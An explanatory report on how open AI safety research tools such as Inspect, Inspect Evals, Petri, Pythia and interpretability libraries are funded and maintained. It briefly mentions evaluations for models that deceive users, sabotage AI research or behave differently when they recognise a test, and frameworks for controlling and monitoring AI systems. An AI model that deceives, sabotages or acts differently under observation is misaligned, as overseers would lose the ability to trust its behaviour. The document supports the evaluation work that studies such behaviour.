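The first programme concerned "systemic" safety, which means protecting society and its essential services from the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gave the spread of fake images as an example of a problem applicants might tackle. The initial funding was £4 million when applications opened in October 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) offered about 20 exploratory 12-month grants of up to £200,000, which would use all of that money if every project received the maximum.

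AISI's grants programme could fund tools. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), AISI's guide for applicants, gives the programme's aim as creating "technical methods, tools and knowledge", and grant holders had to release any software under an open-source licence. But the guide also describes the programme as an addition to AISI's own work on testing models, with a focus on society instead of the models themselves. An outside team proposing a tool like Inspect would have struggled to fit that description.

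More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to a shortlist of 82, and an expert panel assessed those before AISI made the final choice. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all 20 winning projects. Judging by their titles and AISI's brief descriptions, none is mainly shared research infrastructure. For example, researchers planned to study how disinformation might cause disorder during a security incident and how AI in wearable devices affects privacy. The University of Nottingham's project has "learning infrastructure" in its title, but it is about ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

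Two projects come closer to being shared infrastructure. Imperial College London's C3Infer is a framework for running AI models confidentially, and a University of Oxford project on AI agents that operate computers includes evaluations. Other researchers might reuse what these teams make. The projects' titles are weak evidence of this, and even counting both generously as infrastructure, they are only two of the 20 projects.

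AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's *Grants* describes working with outside researchers as essential for developing "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations", so tools were within the fund's scope. The same page states the aim of supporting "novel, cutting-edge research projects" on unresolved questions. The official call (AISI, 2025) also required applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. Many infrastructure projects could meet that condition, but routine maintenance could not easily qualify as novel.

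The fund first planned to pay each team only after it finished its project. After applicants complained, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, partly to help smaller organisations. The original terms would have been especially awkward for a small group of maintainers, who need to pay salaries all year and whose work has no natural end.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment) and on controlling systems that do not. AISI leads it with money from other governments, companies and philanthropies. The project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects.

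The Alignment Project's rules allowed outside teams to build tools. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists code, services and prototypes among the acceptable results, alongside research papers. Grants could cover salaries, computing and licences for software or datasets, but not equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ended. A hosted service like NDIF therefore could not have bought its servers with a grant. It could have asked for cloud computing, which Amazon Web Services provided, but only for the length of the grant.

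According to AISI's *How to apply*, most projects were to last six months to two years, with one year as the default. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly.

The Alignment Project had no separate category for infrastructure. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team likely to deliver. To count as innovative, a proposal had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work".

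An outside team seeking a year's salary to maintain Inspect could have shown that the work was feasible and would benefit many people. But the proposal would probably have failed the innovation criterion, because fixing bugs and keeping up with changes in companies' models are incremental improvements almost by definition. A proposal to build the first version might have met that criterion, but the team would still have had to show how a tool for measuring models helps to make them safer.

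AISI described three of the 60 winners in detail, and none of these projects is mainly infrastructure. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that it hopes will be safe by design. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method with more predictable results. AISI chose these three to show the range of the programme, which also covers mathematics and cognitive science. They therefore don't show how many of the other 57 built tools for the field.

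### Did AISI build tools and buy findings?

On a simple reading, AISI builds tools itself and pays others for research findings. The systemic safety awards and the Alignment Project's criteria fit this reading well. AISI's staff have released other tools since Inspect, including a sandboxing toolkit, a library for experiments on controlling AI systems, and a program that stops an evaluation once its results are precise enough.

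But AISI's staff also produce many findings themselves, and AISI would have little use for Inspect if it left that work to outsiders. In December 2025 *Science* published their study of how conversational AI persuades people. They also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a study of how attackers can corrupt a model's training data. They regularly publish measurements of what new models can do.

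AISI has also paid outsiders for tools. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. It has hired a contractor to maintain Inspect Evals. In both cases AISI was buying work it could use in its own tests.

AISI's needs therefore explain its decisions better than whether a project produces tools or findings. It builds or buys the tools that its testers use, and it holds open competitions for research on questions where it wants ideas from a wider group. AISI built Inspect without such a competition, whereas about one in 15 applicants won a systemic safety grant and about one in 13 won money from the Alignment Project.

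This arrangement works well for a tool that AISI uses every day. It offers much less to maintainers of tools that other safety researchers need but AISI does not, because they would have to present their upkeep as novel research. They also cannot count on regular chances to apply. In February 2026, AISI expected to open another round of the Alignment Project that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to run other academic grants.

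## Who pays to maintain Inspect and its library of tests?

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, ran short of money for upkeep in the autumn of 2025, even though AISI uses it. AISI had launched the collection in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been keeping their own versions of standard tests private, so they repeated one another's work and outsiders could not check it. Tests of AI agents had also been slow and complicated to set up, but with Inspect Evals researchers could run one with a single command.

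Somebody has to keep that command working. Since January 2025 the job has belonged mainly to Arcadia Impact, under contract to AISI.

### What maintenance involves

Much of the work is reviewing other people's code. Some of it comes from volunteers, whom Arcadia Impact organises into groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Over five weeks, the volunteers turn tests described in published papers into tests that run in Inspect. Abbas and colleagues explain that volunteers first write a plan of what the test will cover, how it will score answers and how they will check it. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before any coding starts. Later, volunteers pair up to try each other's tests on part of the data.

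People outside these groups send in changes too. Automated tests check that the basic functions of each new evaluation work, and someone reads the logs to see whether a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. The reader can also spot cheating, or broken tools that made a model fail a task it could otherwise have solved.

Checking scores takes time and money. Running every question on a leading model can be expensive, so contributors often compare a new version's scores with the original's on a random sample of questions, limited to $100 of model use or 10–20% of the data.

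Comparing a new version of a test with the original score is unreliable when the new version is run on only a few questions. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and a contributor tries it on 100 questions. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A correct version of the test would differ from the original score by more than the permitted five points about one time in four, and a maintainer would have to look for an error that did not exist.

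Models can also answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many times to repeat a test, the maintainers run 100 random questions ten times each. They calculate the average variance in a question's score between runs, and the variance in average scores between questions. They then choose enough runs that the first variance, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the second. Further runs would cost more and add little precision.

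When other software changes, a test that has passed all these checks may keep running but behave differently, so its new scores no longer match the old ones. This can go unnoticed more easily than an outright breakdown like the one after the Hugging Face update. The maintainers also have to repeat their manual checks whenever they update a test. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a substantial burden and want to automate the checks.

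Mistakes matter more in a shared collection because other people build on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the one in Inspect Evals. Abbas and colleagues warn that widespread use of the collection could spread errors through the research community.

AISI's money for maintenance and Coefficient Giving's support for the volunteer programme are not interchangeable. Volunteers add tests cheaply, but each one needs review at the start and probably repairs later. Maintenance work increased as the collection grew from more than 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 90 by September.

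### The shortfall in autumn 2025

Arcadia Impact's estimate of £110,000 for the work it had delivered by September 2025 is approximate because its first AISI contract also covered related work. AISI's payments did not cover everything the project needed, as Arcadia Impact had often paid contractors from its own budget, including analysts who built a model for estimating costs.

Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff from September to November, double the existing 1.5. It expected a £53,000 contract, which would pay for only 1.2. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Arcadia attributed the shortfall to budget constraints and a new requirement to include value-added tax (VAT) in the price.

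VAT is a UK sales tax, charged at 20% on most services. The supplier collects it from the customer and passes it to the tax authority. A £60,000 contract leaves the supplier £50,000 for the work if the price includes VAT, or the full £60,000 if the customer pays VAT on top.

The £53,000 seems to be what Arcadia Impact would have had after tax, because it counted the whole sum towards its staff costs. The VAT would then have been another £10,600, enough at the same cost per person to raise the team from 1.2 full-time staff to about 1.4. The tax therefore explains most of the drop from 1.5 to 1.2, but very little of the gap between 1.2 and the 3.0 requested. AISI's budget was the main reason for that gap.

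The form of payment still mattered because AISI's payment carried VAT. AISI is part of the government, so the tax moved money from one public body to another without buying any maintenance. A grant generally carries no VAT if the funder receives no service in return, but AISI was buying a service that its own staff used.

Arcadia Impact used its response times to show how the smaller team would affect users. It aimed to give a first response to a proposed change within three days and follow up within 24 hours, and to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. From past data, it calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. These figures are probably weekly, because 1.2 full-time staff work about 45 hours a week, though the proposal doesn't give a period.

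Even 68 hours made no allowance for growing demand or urgent requests, though major users sometimes needed help within about a day. It also left no time to fix the causes of users' complaints. For example, users wanted to change how a test scored answers without editing its source code, and to run hundreds of copies at once without the system failing.

Most of the engineers worked part-time. The main senior engineer, who had started as a volunteer, worked 20 to 30 hours a week. Another also had a job at an Australian bank, and a third was studying for a degree. Arcadia Impact had just hired Jay Bailey, a former AISI research engineer, as full-time technical lead. It expected three months of AISI funding, which was not enough to cover the team it wanted.

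All these figures come from the organisation that was asking for money. Five AISI staff members wrote supporting statements about the value of the collection, but none assessed the staffing estimate. Sid Black, who works on evaluations that look inside models, said Inspect Evals had let his team test models more widely and make stronger research claims. Art O'Cathain, an AISI software engineer, said bug reports from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect itself.

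Contributors also praised the speed of reviews, which one said usually took less than 24 hours. Users had complained about slow responses before Arcadia Impact set its targets, so these comments suggest that the service had improved. The serious delays described in the proposal were therefore a forecast of what would happen with fewer staff.

### Why three regrantors paid

Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000, or about £37,000, to bring its budget for the three months to £90,000. This would pay for about three full-time staff. Arcadia Impact said that without the money it would have to cut either engineers or managers. Losing engineers would nearly halt most reviews and bug fixes, while losing managers would leave too few people to supervise the engineers, talk to users and look for longer-term funding.

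Three Manifund regrantors provided the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000. He had seen people competently convert tests to Inspect and significantly improve existing ones. He called his contribution a sign of support and argued that the project was valuable enough for a large funder to give "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars".

Nanda gave the last $20,000. He said that evaluation was not his field, but he saw a clear case for better open-source tools and thought people often neglected them. He concluded from the endorsements and the list of organisations using Inspect Evals that the team was doing good work. He agreed with Hobbhahn that a larger funder should eventually take over. A third regrantor gave the other $20,000 but did not explain why in the comments on the proposal. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wrote that he had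 heard good things about Inspect.

These reasons are brief and include no comparison with a research project the same money could have funded. Hobbhahn and Nanda looked at whether people used the collection and whether the team was competent. Neither commented on the 68-hour estimate or asked for a particular research result.

Hobbhahn also had a stake in the outcome, because his organisation, Apollo Research, used Inspect for its own tests and would benefit if the library's tests improved. As a user, he was also well placed to judge their quality. Regranting often involves this trade-off, because the people who know a small field best tend to work in it.

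The costs support the regrantors' view that they could not be the permanent funders. At £90,000 for three months, the team would cost £360,000 a year, or almost half a million dollars. That is nearly five times Manifund's minimum regrantor budget of $100,000.

It is unclear whether a larger funder took over. Inspect Evals survived the autumn, and in February 2026 UK AISI listed it under AISI's own name among the add-ons for Inspect. Arcadia Impact had been doing the daily maintenance, so AISI's name on the list is poor evidence of who pays. The entry also does not show who was paying Arcadia Impact's engineers or for how long.

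### Seven months of work for two months' pay

Hobbhahn had already paid for work on Inspect from his budget. In August 2025 he gave $10,000 to Anthony Duong, a software engineer who maintained SAELens and two other interpretability tools. Duong wanted to add features and tests to Inspect and find out whether this kind of work suited him. He estimated that fully replacing his industry salary would take about $15,000 a month.

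Hobbhahn cited Duong's earlier work on open-source safety tools and called the proposal "an obviously good funding opportunity". After a month he added another $10,000 because Duong was making fast progress. The two had discussed longer-term funding, and the second payment was meant to cover the next month until that funding was confirmed.

Duong ended up working for seven months. The maintainers of Inspect and its related tools accepted 56 of his contributions, including 28 to Inspect and 25 to Inspect Evals. One let testers correct scores after a run, and another allowed Inspect to use tests written for a different framework, Harbor. He also wrote documentation and investigated bugs, but the count excludes some of that work.

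Duong was unpaid for five of the seven months. At the $10,000 a month Hobbhahn had been paying, that work was worth $50,000, two and a half times the total of the regrants. Duong then asked for a third $10,000 to cover one more month while he kept looking for long-term funding.

With the first two payments, Hobbhahn quickly found a capable engineer and got a lot of useful work for the money. But the payments were supposed to lead to longer-term funding, which Duong still did not have after seven months. The later work got done only because he was able and willing to go without pay, which a funder cannot expect of most maintainers.

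Duong said that Arcadia Impact's team had reviewed five of his first six submissions to Inspect Evals within three business days, tested his changes and helped him finish them. Paying one more person to write code therefore did not remove the need to pay reviewers, and may have increased it.

### What Meridian Labs maintains

Meridian Labs built on two of Duong's projects to make a package that runs Harbor tests and another that runs sandboxes on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company. Allaire, who created Inspect, co-founded the nonprofit in 2025 to build open-source tools for AI research and evaluation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joseph J. Allaire*. He is also a visiting researcher at CAISI.

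By February 2026 Meridian maintained more of the add-ons on UK AISI's list than AISI did.

| Type of add-on | AISI | Meridian | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Analysis of results | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Frameworks for particular kinds of test | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools for running and writing tests | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Collections of tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 7 |

AISI's add-ons relate closely to its own security work. They include three of the five sandboxes, a package for writing hacking tests, and a framework for experiments on controlling and monitoring AI systems. Meridian's add-ons are more often general tools. One draws interactive charts of results, another helps organisations run large numbers of tests, and a third lets testers use coding agents such as Claude Code within Inspect.

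UK AISI also worked closely with Meridian on Inspect Scout, which helps researchers search the records of a test for signs that something went wrong, such as an agent failing because of a bug or refusing to do the task. In its manual for Inspect, UK AISI now directs users to write such searches with Scout, so users who follow this advice rely on Meridian's software as well as the government's.

Allaire also links them. PyPI, the index from which people commonly install Python software, lists AISI's Inspect and Inspect Evals under his account, along with several of Meridian's packages. This probably makes it easier to keep the tools working together, but it also means that much of the system still depends on one person, as it did when he was on AISI's staff.

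Meridian's funders are much harder to identify. AISI's list of add-ons names maintainers but not funders or budgets. AISI helped build Scout, but that does not show whether it paid for Meridian's part of the work. Meridian is a US 501(c)(3) charity, so it can accept tax-deductible donations, but this does not reveal where its money comes from.

Meridian Labs released *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), its add-on for coding agents, on 19 November, according to the package index. Its engineers were therefore still maintaining at least some of the tools in late 2026, whether as salaried staff, contractors or volunteers.

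### Why Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian

In May 2026 Meridian also took over development of Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) from the AI company Anthropic. Petri tests AI models for worrying behaviour. A researcher starts with a question, such as whether a model will deceive its user. As Anthropic explained when it released Petri, an automated agent then talks to the model over many turns, playing the users and simulating the tools the model can use. A separate "judge" model scores the conversations.

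Anthropic had released Petri for free in October 2025 and had used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI had also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Researchers outside Anthropic could therefore already use Petri, and the transfer mainly changed who controlled its development.

Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic was using Petri to judge its own models, and a competitor might hesitate to adopt a test whose future versions Anthropic would control. The company compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

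Meridian was also a practical choice because Petri already worked as an add-on to Inspect. Anthropic's announcement of the transfer and the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand both described Inspect itself as one of Meridian's tools. But AISI still publishes Inspect's manual, and the February list distinguishes AISI's add-ons from Meridian's.

Petri's third version came out with the transfer. It separated the auditor, the model that conducts the test, from the model being tested, so that researchers could change either one separately. A new add-on, Dish, made the tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual use. This is meant to make a model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, its tool for studying a chosen behaviour in more depth. By June 2026, UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*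 listed a version of Bloom under Meridian's name.

### What a gift of software pays for

The transfer gave Meridian a working tool. Anthropic had already paid for Petri's design, early testing and three versions of its code. Petri also already had users, including AISI, so Meridian did not have to persuade people to try something new.

Anthropic's announcement mentions no money for maintenance. Dish may need particular attention because it imitates the software around real AI products, which companies update often. Anthropic could still contribute code or staff time, but it did not commit to either in the announcement.

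Running the tests also costs money. A Petri test uses one model as the auditor and another as the judge, in addition to the model under test. Researchers can download the software for free, but they still have to pay to use all three models, and the gift doesn't reduce that cost.

Anthropic's announcement says it transferred Petri so that an independent organisation would run it, but that independence also depends on who pays for maintenance. Meridian can make its own decisions about Petri's code, but it would find it harder to resist a company that provided most of its budget. Anthropic or another AI company could fund some of the work without controlling the results, particularly if Meridian had several funders and published the terms. The announcement does not identify who will pay Meridian to run Petri.

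## Who funded EleutherAI, and why did some funders hold back?

EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia, has made shared tools for AI researchers since 2020. Its supporters are easier to trace than those of Meridian Labs, and include Google, cloud computing companies, AI firms and philanthropies. At least one safety fund refused to support EleutherAI because its work looked to the fund's managers like an effort to make AI more capable.

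### What other researchers reuse

EleutherAI began as a chat server on Discord for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but not released. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020. OpenAI had given few details of its training data, so volunteers assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and published it around New Year 2021. They also wrote GPT-NeoX, software for training a large model on many chips at once. Other teams can use the Pile and GPT-NeoX to train a model without collecting the text or writing the training code themselves.

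The Evaluation Harness is EleutherAI's software for running standard tests on language models consistently. Small differences in method can change the results greatly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, testers usually check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. When EleutherAI compared the full answers instead, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" in place of "C", scores rose by about as much as they would have from increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

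Two teams can therefore give the same model the same test and get very different scores. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, said that published papers contained such disagreements. Teams that use the same open testing code can rule out one common cause of these differences.

Pythia's saved copies can help explain, for example, why a model recites a passage from its training data. The passage may have appeared many times or only near the end of training, or the model may be large enough to memorize almost anything. With Pythia, a researcher can look up when the passage appeared, load the copies saved just before and after it, and give each the opening words. If only the later copy can finish the passage, the model probably learned it in between. Copies saved later still show whether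 the model then forgot it.

The researcher can then repeat the test on larger and smaller models. The first version of Pythia ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained the models on the same text in the same order, which helps separate the effect of size from that of the data. It used Pythia to study memorisation, how models pick up social biases, and how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to recall it.

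Before releasing Pythia, EleutherAI had offered partly trained versions of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX-20B, to anyone who asked, but it reported no serious requests. When it put Pythia online in December 2022, two papers cited the models within a week and a dozen people wrote to say they were excited about them. Some of the difference may be because Pythia came in a range of sizes, and some may be because nobody had to ask for the partly trained versions.

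### Free computers and unpaid work

EleutherAI's first support was free computing time. Leahy already had access to Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, through a Google programme for researchers. The volunteers used them to train two GPT-Neo models, which they released in March 2021, and then the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. To use the chips, they had to work with Google's TensorFlow software, whose documentation EleutherAI called a "kafkaesque nightmare", and an even more obscure extension to it.

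In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to provide the GPUs for a model as large as GPT-3. Neither paid the other. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a version of the model that was easier to run, and publish the parameters for anyone to use. EleutherAI had already planned to do the last two. Biderman told the volunteers that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about breaking Microsoft's monopoly.

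A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project for months. The volunteers released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. CoreWeave also benefited commercially, because it and another company, Anlatan, offered the model through a new hosting service, goose.ai.

The free chips EleutherAI received did not cover salaries. In the spring of 2022 it went so quiet that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Several leaders had left for jobs elsewhere, and Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, a company that works on AI safety. According to EleutherAI's own history, one of Leahy's reasons was the difficulty of getting unpaid people to do boring work. Maintenance includes a lot of boring work, so volunteers are likely to find it harder to keep a tool running than to build an exciting new one.

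Biderman similarly concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She spent the summer planning a nonprofit institute and helped contributors find funding to work part-time. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided what EleutherAI called "critical support" during this period.

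### The nonprofit and its backers

EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023 and said that donations and grants would fund it. By then, more than 20 regular contributors were doing research full-time. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that employees could take on longer projects than volunteers could. Shivanshu Purohit, the chief engineer, said that becoming a nonprofit had allowed EleutherAI to accept money from Stability AI and from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

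The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also listed the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. None of these accounts gives the size of a contribution or separates money for tools from money for research.

Several of the companies probably had business reasons to help. Hugging Face has more to host when there are more open models, and people who train or run those models may rent computers from CoreWeave or Lambda. Such companies can gain from a free tool even if their competitors gain too, but they have less reason to pay for a tool that only a few safety researchers need.

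The US government contributed computing time. Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI, the Canadian research institute Mila, and the German nonprofit LAION shared a major grant to use supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. EleutherAI also taught the laboratory's staff about large language models. Biderman called the grant an exception and urged Congress to fund NAIRR, the national pool of computing resources that NSF now leads.

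### A large grant for interpretability research

In November 2023, Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years. The money was for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire other researchers to help her. It was not for maintaining Pythia, GPT-NeoX or the Evaluation Harness.

Belrose had joined after a friend told her about the research people were doing with Pythia. She revived the Tuned Lens, a method for reading a model's provisional prediction at each stage of its computation. She said she could not have done much of her work without EleutherAI's computers and volunteers. These shared resources therefore helped produce the kind of research that Coefficient Giving chose to fund, although its grant paid for the research and not for the resources.

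In its announcement, Coefficient Giving describes the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI but does not explain the choice further or say whether anyone considered funding the tools as well. Some of the money may have helped the tools indirectly, for example if Belrose's team fixed problems it found in shared code, but the grant's stated purpose did not require this.

Spread evenly, the grant comes to about $660,000 a year. EleutherAI's annual budget was less than $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). On that basis, the grant reserved more than a fifth of the budget for one research programme. The Chronicle also named Hugging Face, Stability AI and the Omidyar Network (the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder) as backers.

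Public tax information adds little. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile by a company that sells accounting services to nonprofits, lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000 but doesn't state the year. It dates the institute's tax-exempt status to November 2023 and has no data from an annual tax return, which would show how the institute spent its money. If spending roughly matched revenue, the assets would cover less than four months of expenses. The money available may be less than that, since assets can include equipment and donations reserved for a particular purpose.

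EleutherAI lists 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. That looks smaller than the group of more than 20 in 2023, but the earlier figure counted contributors doing full-time research and may have included people EleutherAI did not employ. It has kept producing shared resources, including the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text for training models, which it announced in June 2025. It also runs an evaluation coalition that it founded with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, and a programme with the safety nonprofit FAR.AI on making open-weight models safer during training. In its description of itself, EleutherAI names these partners but not its current funders.

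### The Long-Term Future Fund's refusal

Leahy had once applied to the Long-Term Future Fund on EleutherAI's behalf. Oliver Habryka, who took part in the fund's decision, wrote in an April 2023 email that the fund had turned EleutherAI down because its work "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", meaning research that makes AI systems better at tasks rather than safer. The fund told Leahy that it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. Habryka later published the email in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online dialogue with OliviaJ.

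The email does not give the date or amount of the application. Leahy probably applied before Conjecture launched in March 2022. At that time, EleutherAI was best known for releasing larger and larger models, and Pythia did not yet exist. If so, the refusal does not show how the fund would have judged Pythia.

Habryka was also writing as a critic, and he included the episode in a list of reasons for distrusting people at Conjecture. He said Leahy later told others that Coefficient Giving had denied the funding because it did not want to support alignment research at such an early stage. According to Habryka, Coefficient Giving had never assessed a grant to EleutherAI. One of its employees had helped evaluate the application as a member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which might explain some of the confusion. The dialogue does not include Leahy's account.

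Taken at face value, the fund's offer would have paid members of EleutherAI for findings but not for models and code that others could use in their research. Coefficient Giving's later grant to Belrose followed the same pattern, though there is no evidence that the reason was the same.

### Did EleutherAI speed up AI progress?

Habryka does not explain the objection to capabilities research in his email, but the general argument is familiar. EleutherAI gave away training data and software and trained people to use them, and companies need all of these to build better models. Safety researchers benefit too, but far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe. If stronger models arrive sooner as a result, researchers have less time to learn how to control them.

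EleutherAI had answered this by mid-2021 in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It argued that some safety research requires a large model whose internals researchers can inspect. Interpretability research needs the model's parameters, and some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear clearly only in larger models. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted researchers to study them before anyone built models that were that dangerous.

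EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that a fairly simple method worked if a developer spent enough on it. Rich organisations could then copy it, and several were already building similar models. Withholding an open version would do little to stop the most dangerous users but would shut out researchers with small budgets.

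The group did rule out releasing a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the example gave funders little idea of where between those two sizes EleutherAI would stop releasing models.

Later events support parts of both arguments. EleutherAI had cited OpenAI's estimate that others could copy its work within about six months. Even with free chips, EleutherAI took about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper was published to release GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about one-ninth the size of GPT-3. Copying GPT-3 was therefore harder than the reply suggested, at least for volunteers. But better-funded groups soon released larger models. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth among the largest public models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. If EleutherAI had released nothing, the public would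 probably still have had a large open model within months.

This reduces EleutherAI's responsibility for speeding up AI, but also the credit it can take for giving safety researchers access. Its most distinctive contribution was work that others were not providing, and Pythia is the best example. Pythia's models were too weak to interest a company seeking a leading product, but the copies saved during training and the record of the data order were very useful for research. GPT-NeoX is harder to defend on these grounds, because training software is at least as useful to a company as to a safety researcher. The Evaluation Harness can help outsiders check models, but it can also help developers improve them. A funder worried about capabilities could reasonably have paid for Pythia and refused to pay for a larger model.

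Some of EleutherAI's work fed into commercial AI. Its own history lists Stable Diffusion among the projects its members started or contributed to. Bau gave this image generator as an example of the harm an open release can do. Stability AI hired most of the members who had experience generating images from text. Ben Wang, who worked on GPT-J, went to OpenAI to do language model research. Gao also went to OpenAI, but to work on alignment.

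Biderman's statement to the Senate forum adds to the case that open work speeds up progress. She called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and said that EleutherAI had been reproducing Minerva, a mathematics model that Google had kept private. She was asking for public money, so she had reason to stress innovation. Her statement is consistent with the earlier argument if copying an old model speeds up progress only a little but inventing new methods in the open speeds it up a lot. But a funder who wanted AI to advance more slowly would have found her statement worrying.

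There is also evidence that EleutherAI's work benefited safety research. Bau's laboratory used GPT-J to study how language models store facts and how to edit them, years before it built NDIF. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its research. These figures don't separate safety research from other uses or show how much of the research would have happened with other models.

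Belrose wrote in EleutherAI's history that she disagreed "pretty strongly" with the many people concerned about alignment who thought open models could speed up dangerous AI or put it in the wrong hands. Whatever Coefficient Giving thought of open models, its grant to her shows that it was willing to fund safety research at an organisation that released them.

### The fear of another OpenAI

By 2025 potential donors had a different worry. Biderman told the Chronicle that major foundations asked her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

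OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could pay investors limited profits. OpenAI then released GPT-3 without the source code. Donors to an open research laboratory had helped build a company that kept its most important work private.

EleutherAI had been offered a similar route. According to the Chronicle, a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined. The Chronicle doesn't name the investor or any foundation that turned EleutherAI down over this fear, so the article shows that donors raised the question but not that EleutherAI lost a grant because of it.

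For a donor who pays for tools, the main risk comes after the first release. People who have already downloaded Pythia can keep using it whatever EleutherAI becomes, but a commercial EleutherAI could stop fixing the Evaluation Harness for outside users or charge for new versions. Biderman's refusal of the $100 million is good evidence of her intentions, though it would not bind a later director.

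Donors who hold back for this reason may make the problem worse. The Chronicle reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away EleutherAI employees at three or four times their pay. With less money from foundations, EleutherAI would find it harder to keep the people who maintain its tools and to refuse an investor's offer.

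## How did small grants sustain open interpretability tools?

Interpretability researchers also rely on three projects much smaller than EleutherAI, which had an institute and a budget of almost $3 million a year. TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia have often had only one or two engineers each. Much of their known funding came in small grants that lasted a few months, often from people who already knew the tools well.

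### What the three tools do

With TransformerLens, a researcher can change a model's activations to find where it keeps a piece of information. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" and predicts "Mary". The researcher saves the activations, then runs the sentence again with the names swapped, so that the model predicts "John". During this second run, the researcher replaces the new activations with the saved ones, one place at a time. If a replacement changes the prediction to "Mary", that part of the model was probably carrying the information about who gets the bag.

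The activations are hard to interpret. GPT-2 small represents each word at each layer as a list of 768 numbers, and a single number may reflect several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns this list into a much longer one whose entries, called features, are almost all zero. SAELens is a library for training these autoencoders.

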